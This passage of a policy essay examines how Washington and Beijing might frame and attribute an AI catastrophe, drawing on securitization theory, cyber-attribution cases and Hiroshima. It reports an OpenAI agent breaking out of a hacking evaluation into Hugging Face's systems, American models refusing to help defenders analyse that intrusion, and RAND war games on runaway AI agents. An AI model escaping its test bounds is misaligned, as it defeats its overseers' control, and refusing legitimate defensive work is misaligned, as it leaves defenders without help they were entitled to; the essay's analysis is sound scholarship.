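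*Against Aschenbrenner* uses Sears's findings to criticise Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay "Situational Awareness", one of the best-known American arguments for racing. The essay contains "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. Of its seven uses of "existential", three refer to a race with China and only one clearly refers to the danger AI poses to humanity. Word counts are crude evidence, but the essay's summary of its position also starts with the claims that superintelligence is a matter of national security and that America must lead, and only then adds that people must not get it wrong.

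*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, builds on Sears and uses the history of the bomb to explain why timing matters. According to its author's summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, people disagreed at first about whether the bomb threatened humanity. Harry Truman was half persuaded that it needed international control, and Joseph Stalin seems never to have considered the idea. By the time most people recognised the danger, armed forces and alliances were organised around the weapon, which made it hard to remove. Because the chance of nuclear war in any one year looked small, each generation of politicians could leave the problem to the next.

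The author thinks the same could happen with AI. A catastrophe might break the pattern, since a danger that has just killed people no longer looks remote. But if the power grid, the army and the largest companies already depend on advanced AI when the accident happens, a government that accepts the claim about humanity may still find it too disruptive to act on.

### Who would push each story

AI companies have reasons to present an incident either as a matter of rivalry with China or as a danger shared by all countries. In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt warned Congress that regulation could slow American companies to China's benefit. A company whose system had just caused a disaster would face lawsuits and new rules, which would give it strong reason to talk about Chinese competition, or about a foreign hacker who might have tampered with its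 system. Yet Altman and other company leaders also signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which puts the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. After an accident at a competitor, a company might well prefer to talk about the shared danger, especially if the new rules required a licence that it already had the staff to obtain.

Security agencies are fairly predictable because their job is to find adversaries. They also hold the classified evidence, which gives them an advantage in the first days, when nobody else can check what they say. Legislators can win attention by naming an enemy. Even without a disaster to point to, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended in 2024 a program modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI.

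Scientists have been the main advocates of treating an AI catastrophe as a threat to all of humanity. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together Chinese and Western researchers, issued joint statements from Venice, Beijing and Oxford that treat catastrophic AI risk as a matter for all states. Experts had some success making a similar case about the ozone hole and nuclear winter. In the 1940s, though, the physicists who wanted international control of atomic energy lost to people with better access to the government. Scientists also don't all take the same side. The physicist Edward Teller pressed for bigger nuclear weapons and later helped spread false claims about Soviet capabilities.

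Beijing appeals both to the interests of humanity and to its own national interests. Xi made the first kind of appeal in Shanghai in July 2026 and again in Shenzhen in November, when he called for AI to stay under human control. China has long spoken this way about nuclear weapons and the climate, as the academic book *Chinese Macrosecuritization* describes. Such appeals require little of Beijing and present China as the responsible power. In disputes over Chinese companies, the Commerce Ministry and the state media defend national interests instead. After an accident in an American laboratory, they could combine the two by saying that American recklessness had endangered the world, which American officials would hear as an accusation.

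### The accusations of summer 2026

Washington and Beijing accused each other over AI throughout the summer of 2026, although nobody had died and no power grid had failed. The first dispute concerned Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic bars users in China, but people there still reach its products through VPNs and proxy services. At the start of July, security researchers published evidence of hidden code in the tool. *Alibaba bans Claude Code over hidden Chinese user tracking* (Stan, 2026) reported that the code used concealed markers to flag Chinese users by their time zone and proxy.

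On 2 July the technology company Alibaba told staff they could not use Claude Code at work from 10 July because of "back-door risks". Shen (2026) described the internal notice in *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns*, published in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. The government followed on 8 July, when the National Vulnerability Database, part of the Chinese industry ministry's network, warned of a "security backdoor" that could send users' locations and identifying details to Anthropic's servers, according to *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026). Anthropic said the feature was necessary for security, as Hale (2026) reported in *China warns users of alleged 'security backdoor vulnerabilities' in Anthropic's Claude Code*.

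The hidden code was real, and Chinese users had good reason to object to it. The official database called the backdoor a severe threat, but it advised users to uninstall the tool or upgrade to a version without the code, as a regulator would for an ordinary software flaw.

The second dispute began a week later, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a very large, publicly downloadable model that did well at programming and reasoning. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of training it on answers from Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, and of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips abroad. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, noted that Kratsios offered no evidence that Kimi K3 was trained on Fable's answers. Researchers disagreed about whether the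 timing of the two releases made this possible. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, reported that others pointed to Moonshot's own technical innovations.

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, then raised the possibility of sanctions. On 27 July, China's Commerce Ministry called the American threats "AI hegemony" and promised "all necessary measures" in reply, according to Global Times' *China slams US' planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). In September, after more accusations, the ministry argued that distillation was a normal technique and that some American companies had used it on Chinese models. Its spokesperson threatened countermeasures and offered constructive talks on AI in the same statement, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

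In early September, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing warned of a cycle of escalation that could undermine the planned talks. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, lists further American steps, including restrictions on Chinese humanoid robots and power inverters. Xiao also writes that the official notice about Claude prompted Alibaba's ban, but the ban came six days before the notice. The order matters a little because a company protecting itself was the first to treat the hidden code as a security danger, and the state took up the claim afterwards.

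The measures were milder than the language. Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that by mid-October Washington had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List, its main export blacklist, for distillation. Anthropic had meanwhile added technical barriers, including one that stops users from editing a conversation's history to extract the model's reasoning.

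Within days, the government took firmer action. It ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, and Beijing called the order an overstretching of national security, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). On 19 October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese firms over a different case, in which a jury had convicted a former Google engineer of stealing trade secrets, as the Associated Press reported in *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms* (2026). Those sanctions were easier to justify because a court had examined the evidence.

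By the theory's standard, securitization stopped partway. Officials on both sides spoke of national security within days of a commercial dispute, and their governments mostly went along. But nobody seriously claimed that either country's survival was at stake, and in September the two governments still agreed to set up their channel for AI incidents. The summer is therefore fair evidence of how officials first frame an incident, but weaker evidence of how far they would go after a disaster, when a claim that survival was at stake would be much easier to believe.

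Xiao cites a real loss of control that summer as a reason to cooperate. By Xiao's account, an OpenAI agent escaped during testing into an environment belonging to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and people contained it with help from an open-source Chinese model.

### When a national story helps

Treating AI as a national security matter can also bring money and attention to safety. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a government that fears AI-designed biological weapons. It might require its own developers to add safeguards and DNA sellers to screen orders more strictly, which would also make people in other countries safer. If Washington forced AI companies to protect their models from Chinese spies, the models would also be harder for criminals to steal. Xiao reports that the Trump administration's executive order and memorandum of June 2026 placed AI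 safety within national security and promoted the testing of advanced models. An administration that dislikes global rules might have done less about a danger it saw as shared by everyone.

Treating an AI incident as a national security matter may be the quickest way to get action on dangers that a state can reduce by guarding itself. The case for doing so is much weaker when the danger comes from the state's own rush to develop AI. After a loss of control at an American laboratory, security officials could fund better containment while also demanding a faster program, arguing that China must not get there first. *Against Aschenbrenner* predicts that any national framing will speed up development unless people see the AI itself as the threat.

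Framing AI as a threat to all of humanity also has critics. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) ask whether Sears's approach would protect humanity or extend the power of those who claim to speak for it. Bareis and Ackerl argue that talk of catastrophic AI already shapes policy and who holds power. An emergency declared in the name of humanity could justify surveillance that no parliament would otherwise accept. Belfield thinks securitization takes a question out of ordinary politics, which may be both necessary to get states to cooperate at all and dangerous.

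Another objection is that securitization theory explains outcomes better than it predicts them. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016), in *'Securitization' revisited*, describe it as an attempt to explain how a problem acquires its security character and how a policy becomes possible. But observers can often tell whether an audience has accepted a claim only from what it does next. After a disaster, a scholar can explain a treaty by saying that the audience accepted the story about humanity, or an arms race by saying that it accepted the national story. Sears's three conditions improve on this because an observer can check them before the outcome is known.

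In late 2026 the conditions in Sears's theory mostly favour treating AI as a matter of national security. China is only months behind the United States, so the balance of power in AI is unsettled. Companies and officials who talk about rivalry have the attention of both governments, and Trump describes AI as a race that someone will win. The theory would therefore predict something like the summer's accusations. It would not obviously predict the incident channel, although a defender could reply that a channel is far short of extraordinary action to save humanity. The third condition, leaders' beliefs about the threat, is the one that a catastrophe could change overnight, and those beliefs would depend heavily on whom they thought responsible.

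## Who gets blamed: attribution in cyber and AI incidents

Attribution is the judgement of who or what caused an incident, and whether it was deliberate. After the blackout, leaders in Washington and Beijing would want one within hours. Governments have investigated foreign hackers since the late 1990s, and their experience gives some idea of how long a good answer takes, how much evidence an accuser will show and how the accused will reply.

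### Four questions

Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, object to the common idea that investigators either solve an attribution problem or fail to. They describe a process that starts with technical details and works up to political judgements. For an event like the blackout, it helps to separate four questions:

- Which machines did the damage come through? Engineers can often work this out from logs and code, although attackers usually route their work through hijacked computers in other countries.
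- Who operated those machines? Investigators look for habits, such as reused software, regular working hours and careless mistakes.
- Who sponsored the operators? A government may have given the order, paid for the work, looked the other way or known nothing about it.
- What did they intend?

Certainty tends to fall from each question to the next. Rid and Buchanan give the example of a cyberattack that causes a small power cut. The attacker may have meant it as a warning, tried and failed to do something much worse, or broken the system by accident while exploring it. An engineer could establish exactly how the power failed without learning which of these was true.

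Many of the clues are also easy to fake. When the United States charged five Chinese army officers with hacking in 2014, prosecutors pointed out that the hacking followed Shanghai business hours and paused at lunchtime. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky suspected that Spanish speakers had written a spying program called Careto, partly because its code contained Spanish slang. A patient attacker could imitate either pattern. Linking an operator to a government therefore often takes intercepted messages or human spies. American investigators traced a large 1998 intrusion into Pentagon networks to Russia only after combining the computer evidence with other intelligence, including old overhead photographs of suspect buildings. Officials rarely want to publish such material, so others may never see the evidence that convinced a government.

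Good attribution also takes time, and Rid and Buchanan warn that political events can move faster than the investigation. They mention the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in June 1914. Austria-Hungary sent an official, Friedrich von Wiesner, to investigate, and on 13 July he reported that he had found no proof of the Serbian government's involvement. Ten days later Austria-Hungary sent Serbia the ultimatum that led to the First World War. Its ministers had wanted to act against Serbia for years, and their decision didn't depend on Wiesner's findings.

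### From attack to accusation

The table compares five well-known cyberattacks. The times run from the day each attack came to light to a formal accusation by the United States.

| Attack | Accused | Time to accusation | Evidence shown at that point | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures, November 2014 | North Korea | Under four weeks | Similarities to earlier North Korean code and servers | Denial, with an offer of a joint investigation |
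| WannaCry, May 2017 | North Korea | Seven months | Very little until criminal charges in 2018 | Denial |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Russia | Seven and a half months | A short statement, with details in charges in 2020 | Denial |
| Olympic Destroyer, February 2018 | Russia | 32 months | A detailed indictment of six military intelligence officers | Denial |
| SolarWinds, December 2020 | Russia | Three weeks for "likely Russian", four months to name the agency | Technical advice for victims, little on the link to the agency | Denial |

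The FBI kept part of its evidence on the Sony hack secret, and several independent researchers doubted its conclusion that North Korea was responsible. Washington refused North Korea's proposal for a joint investigation, despite a threat of serious consequences. Three days after the accusation, North Korea's internet connection failed for several hours. Pyongyang blamed the United States, and Washington never publicly settled whether it was responsible. Even a small dispute like this can produce a second unexplained incident before anyone has resolved the first.

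WannaCry is the nearest precedent for a leaked AI model. It locked computers around the world, including those of British hospitals and Chinese universities, and demanded payment. The attackers, who were North Korean according to Washington, had built it around a tool that unknown people had stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and published. The state-run China Daily held the NSA partly responsible within days of the attack, months before the United States accused anyone.

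How quickly a government accuses someone depends partly on its existing disputes. Ukraine, which was already fighting Russian-backed forces, blamed Russia for the NotPetya malware within days, while Britain and the United States waited until the following February. NotPetya also damaged companies outside Ukraine, including the Russian oil company Rosneft, so even people who accepted that Russian officers had released it could disagree about how much of the harm those officers intended.

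The Olympic Destroyer malware shows how attackers can lay a false trail. It disrupted computer systems during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. It contained a fragment that matched tools used by North Korean hackers, and in the following days security companies suggested links to North Korea, China and Russia. Kaspersky's researchers then found that the fragment did not fit the rest of the program, so someone had probably planted it. Athletes from North and South Korea had marched together at the ceremony. If South Korea had trusted the first clue, it might have abandoned a promising thaw with the North over an attack by Russian officers.

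In the SolarWinds case, hackers hid spying code in an update to widely used American software. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said on 18 December 2020 that Russia was clearly responsible. The next day, President Trump suggested on Twitter that it might have been China, although the evidence implicated Russia. His own intelligence agencies said in January that Russia was the likely source. The episode had few consequences because Trump was about to leave office.

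These delays don't mean that the culprits were impossible to find. Egloff observes in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that states have become better at attribution and that, contrary to the usual view, much of the significant activity has been attributed. Accusing a state in public is a separate decision, and governments often wait for allies, criminal charges or a convenient moment. A government whose hospitals had run out of power would not be so patient. It might well identify the right culprit in two months, but it would have to act in the first two days.

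### Accusations between Washington and Beijing

In May 2023 Microsoft and the intelligence agencies of the United States and its closest allies announced that Chinese state hackers, whom Microsoft calls Volt Typhoon, had broken into American critical infrastructure. American agencies later said the hackers were preparing to disrupt these systems in a future crisis.

China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center replied with three reports in 2024. It claimed that Volt Typhoon was a criminal group and that American agencies had invented the Chinese connection, partly to win larger budgets. It also cited a leaked CIA tool that it said let American hackers plant foreign-language text in their code to mislead investigators. Chinese officials may have been less categorical in private. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that, at a Geneva meeting in December 2024, they had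 made ambiguous remarks that the Americans present took as an admission and a warning over Taiwan.

China made its own accusations in 2025. In April, police in Harbin offered rewards for three people they called NSA agents, over attacks on computer systems at the Asian Winter Games. In October, the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the centre that keeps China's standard time, and claimed that sabotage there could have disrupted finance, communications and the power supply. Like American indictments, these announcements named culprits and listed tools. Outsiders can't easily check either side's claims. A Chinese citizen who has heard only Beijing's version has about as much reason to suspect the NSA of causing a blackout as an American has to suspect Volt Typhoon.

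American charges against China continued in 2026. In August, Jones (2026) reported on court records about a years-long hacking campaign that had reached the Department of Energy and power companies (*Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure*). In October, DiMolfetta (2026) described new research that traced a three-year operation against government, defence and infrastructure networks (*China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*). An American official who had read these findings would reasonably suspect China first if the grid failed. But finding Chinese hackers in a power company's network would not prove that they had caused the blackout. If they had been there for years, investigators would probably find traces of them whoever was responsible.

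### What AI adds

An AI system can cause harm without anyone directing it. Traditional attribution assumes a chain of people leading to someone who wanted the attack, or at least the intrusion. If a laboratory loses control of a system, investigators may correctly trace the damage to the model and the model to its owner, and then find that nobody gave the order. The owner's government would have trouble proving this, because an attacker would also claim it was an accident.

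Investigators who identify the model used in an incident may still not know who was using it, as in the South Korean bank breaches. Anyone can run an open-weight model, one whose internal parameters its maker has published, and a thief can run a stolen one. A model may also resemble another company's product. In December 2024 testers noticed that a new DeepSeek model's responses often identified it as ChatGPT, probably because its training data contained ChatGPT's answers.

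Suppose that before looking at any technical evidence, American analysts think there is a 30% chance China caused the blackout deliberately. They then find a Chinese-made model on the infected machines. They estimate that a Chinese model would turn up in 90% of Chinese attacks and in 40% of other cases, since criminals and other governments use Chinese models too.

Now imagine 1,000 such blackouts. China would be behind 300 of them, and 270 of those would involve a Chinese model. Of the other 700, 280 would involve one as well. The analysts know only that they are looking at one of these 550 cases, and China is responsible for 270 of them:

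270 ÷ (270 + 280) ≈ 49%

The discovery has raised the chance only from 30% to about even, though it would sound damning on the news. A rarer clue would raise it much more. If the model were a secret one found in only 2% of the other cases, the chance would rise to about 95%. If Chinese models became so popular that 80% of other attackers used them, finding one would raise the chance to only about 33%.

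The starting estimate also makes a large difference. An analyst who began at 60%, after months of reading about Volt Typhoon, would reach 77% on the original evidence, while one who began at 5% would reach 11%, even though both reasoned correctly. *Honing Cyber Attribution* proposes correcting technical methods for false positives of this kind by estimating how likely a particular state is to hand such operations to outside groups. This makes the starting estimate explicit, so other people can dispute it.

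The Chinese leadership would know whether China had carried out an attack, unless some agency had acted without permission. If China had not, the leadership would see American officials present a 49% suspicion as a finding and would probably conclude that they were lying. That conclusion would be reasonable given what Beijing knew, though the Americans might believe what they were saying.

AI also weakens some of the older clues, such as an attacker's working hours and slang, because a program can run around the clock and a model can write fluently in dozens of languages. Investigators have also inferred state involvement from an attack's difficulty. Rid and Buchanan note that few governments could have built Stuxnet, the program that wrecked Iranian nuclear centrifuges, because its makers needed rare knowledge and real centrifuges to test it on. If AI puts difficult attacks within reach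 of small groups, difficulty becomes weaker evidence that a state was responsible. However, a company that runs a model on its own servers may have a record of every instruction a user gave it, which is better evidence than investigators of older attacks usually had.

### Two AI incidents

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that hackers had used Claude to do 80 to 90% of the work in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. It said the attacks succeeded in a small number of cases, and that it had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. China's Foreign Ministry replied that China opposes hacking and acts against it. Several security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for them to check its conclusion.

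In this case, anyone judging by the model's origin would have blamed the United States. Anthropic had other evidence because the hackers needed accounts on its service. If they had run a downloaded model on their own computers, no company would have had records of their activity. Beijing also had an easy reason to discount the accusation, since it came from an American company that keeps Chinese users off its products.

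The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 was different because the people responsible for the intruder had not meant it to attack. Hugging Face reported the intrusion in mid-July without knowing whose AI agent it was. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own models had done it during an evaluation of their hacking abilities, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, accepted that OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to Alspach's *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (2026).

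A Chinese model helped with the investigation. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) reported that Hugging Face first asked leading American models to analyse data from the break-in, but the models refused because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company then turned to GLM-5.2, an open model from Zhipu that anyone can download. Xiao cited this episode as a reason to cooperate, but neither government took part in it. Beijing has been promoting open models as an alternative to American ones, and OpenAI responded by giving Hugging Face special access to its own models for defensive work.

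For some days, then, Hugging Face did not know who was responsible for the intrusion. This did little harm because both companies were American, nobody was hurt, and OpenAI came forward. If the same models had got into a Chinese power company instead, Chinese investigators might have correctly traced the intruder to American machines and correctly judged it more capable than any public model. They could then easily have concluded, wrongly, that an American agency had sent it.

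OpenAI's disclosure would also have been much harder to make, because the company would have had to admit to a foreign government that an unreleased American model had attacked that country's power supply, while lawyers and White House officials debated the wording. Each day of delay would have made an innocent explanation less believable. Some governments that controlled the evidence have left outsiders uncertain for years, as the Soviet Union did after the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, and people still dispute where COVID-19 came from. Delangue could accept an assurance from another American company, but a Chinese minister would have wanted to see the test records.

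### The outages of November 2026

Americans experienced a milder version of the blackout in November 2026. Microsoft's email and other tools failed on the 12th, and the next day the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the country for more than four hours. Over the following days JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines, Apple and Marriott reported technical trouble, as did the NSA, whose classified internal network slowed down. ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026) listed mostly mundane explanations. Chase blamed a software bug, and aviation officials said that work to replace old copper wiring had flooded an ageing system with data.

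Matishak (2026), in *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*, reported that politicians in both parties feared that foreign adversaries were secretly behind the failures. The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, had said on television that AI might have caused the grounding of flights. On 18 November he told a House committee that he was "98 percent confident" that hacking by adversaries had not caused the outages. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, told the same hearing that there was no sign of an orchestrated foreign attack, and pointed to how much faster organisations were patching and upgrading old systems.

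Nobody in Matishak's account of the hearing named China, and no senior American official appears to have publicly blamed it. Officials could have accused China, since DiMolfetta's article about Volt Typhoon had come out two weeks before the first outage. Chinese state media did not openly exploit the episode either. Xinhua's *美情报高官：近期多起技术宕机无关黑客攻击* (2026) relayed the American officials' denials without comment, under a headline saying the outages had nothing to do with hacking.

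This is modest evidence that Washington does not automatically blame Beijing when something breaks, but the circumstances favoured calm. The affected companies and agencies could each offer a cause within days, and most services came back quickly. Trump was also on his way to meet Xi in Shenzhen, and Stan (2026), in *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*, described the outages as following him there. An accusation that week would have wrecked the meeting, so the administration had a diplomatic reason to play down any suspicion of Beijing, as well as good evidence that it was unfounded.

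Price and Cooper (2026), in *Rubio says 'zero' information that US outages are linked*, reported that even staunch allies of Trump accused the administration of lying or hiding the true cause of the outages. Secretary of State Marco Rubio insisted there was "zero evidence" that another state was involved. A week later, ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) reported that some analysts found the official account plausible, while Vasant Dhar of New York University thought nobody had fully explained anything. If the power had been off for a week and people had died, a president who said China was innocent would have faced much stronger distrust, including from his own supporters.

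### Does blame lead to escalation?

Blaming a state for a cyberattack need not lead to military conflict. The United States responded to the Sony attack with sanctions, and to SolarWinds with sanctions and the expulsion of Russian diplomats. No state is known to have openly used military force against another solely because of a cyberattack. Two strikes are usually cited as exceptions: an American drone strike in 2015 that killed a hacker working for the Islamic State, and an Israeli air strike in 2019 on a building that Israel said Hamas hackers were using. Both took place in conflicts that were already violent, and neither targeted a state.

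Surveys suggest that the American public is similarly restrained. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found in 2019 that people were less willing to escalate after a cyberattack than after a conventional or nuclear attack, even when the effects were the same. Kathryn Hedgecock and Lauren Sukin argued in 2023 that secrecy explains more of this restraint than the type of weapon does, because people support retaliation less when they are unsure who attacked or when the attack has not become public. Experiments that Marcelo Leal and Paul Musgrave published the same year suggest that support for retaliation depends heavily on how much harm an attack does. In a separate study, Schneider found that players in war games at the US Naval War College also tended to hold back after cyberattacks.

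All this evidence comes from hypothetical attacks or from real ones that killed few people, if any. States that hack their rivals usually choose operations they expect to get away with, so most attacks on record were designed not to start a war. An AI catastrophe would by definition do far more damage, and it might be an accident. If harm matters as much as Leal and Musgrave's results suggest, the restraint could disappear when it would be most useful.

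The exercises closest to the blackout scenario took place in 2025 at RAND, an American research organisation. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour sessions with 50 players in all, 17 of them current or former government officials. They played senior members of the National Security Council advising the president. They learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and that other countries had reported similar attacks, but they were not told who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

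The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would stop China from moving elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had done it, they thought they would need to work with China quickly to lock down networks. They saw these responses as mutually exclusive, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking it for close help against a runaway system.

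Every group said that a back channel to Beijing, set up in advance, would help against a rogue AI. Such a channel is part of what the incident channel agreed in September 2026 could provide. In every session, some players wanted plans to develop and deploy AI defences quickly, so even players who wanted to work with China against a runaway system might have ended the crisis with a faster AI program.

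The exercises are good evidence that American officials would see attribution as the decision on which the others depend, but weaker evidence of what officials would do. Nobody played China, so no Chinese team could misread an American move or offer unexpected help. The organisers also settled the hardest question by announcing in the second half that AI agents were responsible. A real National Security Council might hear that as one agency's opinion, while another still blamed China.

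Uncertainty may also restrain leaders. A president who is only half sure that China is responsible must weigh the risk of starting a war with a nuclear power by mistake, and Hedgecock and Sukin's findings suggest that the public would be slower to demand retaliation. Governments have sometimes kept the public uncertain on purpose. During the Korean War, American officials knew that Soviet pilots were secretly flying against American aircraft, but they kept quiet, partly because they feared that public anger would push them into a wider war. After an ambiguous AI incident, two governments that wanted to avoid a fight could similarly leave the cause officially unknown while their engineers fixed the fault.

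But a president can wait only if he thinks the danger has passed. The RAND players said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards more aggressive and preventive action. Doubt about the culprit therefore favours patience after a single burst of damage, but fear of another strike works against it while the blackout is still spreading. The players looked for steps that made sense whoever was to blame, such as better defending power and military networks and cutting off data centres that might be infected. They also wanted ways to deter other states from taking advantage of the crisis. If that meant sending ships and aircraft towards Taiwan, Chinese officials would have to judge whether they were seeing a precaution or the start of an attack, with no better evidence than the Americans had about the blackout.

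## When a disaster shows how powerful the technology is

Even if the American and Chinese governments agreed within a week on who caused the blackout, they and every other government would have learned that an AI system can shut down the power grids of several large countries at once.

The demonstration effect occurs when a disaster or display shows states how powerful a technology is and so makes them want it more. Securitization needs someone to present the event as a threat to survival and an audience to accept the claim. The demonstration effect needs only officials who see what happened and work out what it would mean to have the same ability or face a rival who has it. A rough way to tell them apart is to ask whether the government would have done the same if nobody had presented the event as a threat to survival. The two often occur together, because a minister who has seen what a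 weapon can do is more likely to present it as a threat.

### Danger and power in the same event

Officials can learn from a disaster that a technology is dangerous, that it is powerful, or both. In May 1937 the German airship Hindenburg caught fire in New Jersey, killing 36 people and helping end passenger travel by airship. No government concluded that it needed more airships, because the fire revealed no ability anyone could use and aeroplanes were already taking over the business. An atomic bomb that destroys a city, by contrast, gives governments as much reason to want the technology as to fear it.

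Which reason governments act on depends partly on whether they can aim the harm. A government has little use for a technology that is as likely to hurt its own people as the enemy's. It also depends on who already has the technology. A state without it may see restraint as a promise to stay weak, while a state that is ahead may fear losing its lead. Restraint is easier when a state can give up one use of a technology and keep the rest.

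It is hard to predict whether a blackout caused by an AI system would make other states want the technology. If a state had launched the system on purpose, others would see a weapon that worked. The technology would look much less attractive if a laboratory had lost control of a powerful system, but officials elsewhere might decide that the laboratory had been careless and that their own engineers would do better.

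### Hiroshima and the Baruch Plan

The Soviet Union already had an atomic project when the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, but it was small. Its scientific director, the physicist Igor Kurchatov, had fewer than a hundred people in his Moscow laboratory in the spring of 1944, and that September he complained to Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, that the work was going badly. Stalin had plenty of information. Spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had reported on the British and American project for years, and at the Potsdam conference on 24 July 1945 Truman told him that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force.

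The bomb killed tens of thousands of people in Hiroshima at once and perhaps 140,000 by the end of 1945. On 20 August Stalin signed an order that put the Soviet project under a special committee led by Beria, with priority for people and materials. According to an account that appeared decades later, Stalin told Kurchatov and the munitions minister, Boris Vannikov, that Hiroshima had shaken the whole world and destroyed the balance of power, and that he wanted a bomb as soon as possible. The CIA estimated in 1950 that between 330,000 and 460,000 people worked on the project. The first Soviet bomb exploded on 29 August 1949.

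Stalin did not need to persuade the public. Soviet newspapers said little about Hiroshima, and his order to build a bomb was secret. The Americans also helped by proving that a bomb was possible. Within a week of Hiroshima, they published a general account of how they had made it, which the Soviet government translated and printed.

Governments also drew the lesson that the bomb was dangerous. In January 1946 the first resolution of the United Nations General Assembly created a commission to propose controls on atomic energy. American advisers, with the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer as the leading scientist among them, had concluded that inspection alone would fail, because the same uranium and much of the same equipment can serve a power station or a bomb. They wanted an international body to own the dangerous parts of the industry. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version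 to the commission on 14 June 1946. Its main terms were:

- An international authority would own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, starting with uranium mines, and would license and inspect the rest.
- States that broke the rules would face swift punishment, and no permanent member of the UN Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator.
- Controls would begin in stages, with a survey of the world's uranium among the first.
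- Once the system worked, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had and share the rest of its knowledge.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and they would discuss controls separately. He also refused to give up the veto. On 1 July, while the talks continued, the United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent.

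The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over the order of steps, and each proposed an order that would have left the other exposed if the process broke down halfway. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union could have shown foreigners its uranium and halted its project while the United States still had bombs and the knowledge to make more. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States could have destroyed its bombs while relying on Stalin's word that he was not building any.

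The plan may have failed because it favoured the United States. The Soviet Union would also have been in a minority in the new authority, and Dean Acheson, the State Department official whose committee had sponsored the original idea, expected the veto clause to guarantee a Soviet refusal. But Stalin ordered the crash program ten months before Baruch spoke, so the plan's unfairness cannot explain that decision. David Holloway, a leading historian of the Soviet bomb, concludes that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb even if Roosevelt had told him about the American project during the war. A fairer plan might have put Stalin in a more awkward position, but it probably wouldn't have stopped him from building the bomb.

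Hiroshima is the best explanation for how quickly and how far the Soviet project grew. The project was already running, but Stalin kept it small until he saw the result of the American effort, which he had known about for years. Other things surely helped it grow. The war with Germany had ended in May 1945, which freed scientists and factories, and Soviet teams had found a large stock of uranium in Germany.

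Sears reads the episode as a defeat for the story about humanity. The demonstration effect is another part of the explanation, because the bomb had already been proved in war and Stalin feared facing it without one of his own. The comparison with AI is limited, since the bomb did exactly what its makers intended, to an enemy's city. An escaped AI system would be a less attractive demonstration to a rival. The United States also had a monopoly in 1945, which it does not have in AI.

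### Sputnik

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite. It weighed about 84 kilograms and only orbited the Earth and sent out a radio signal. But the rocket that launched it was also a missile that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Five days later, Dwight Eisenhower told reporters that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions "one iota". RUSI's *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?* recounts that the launch caused panic in the United States over a perceived gap in space technology, and that by 1958 Eisenhower was arguing that such a gap would threaten American leadership and security if it lasted.

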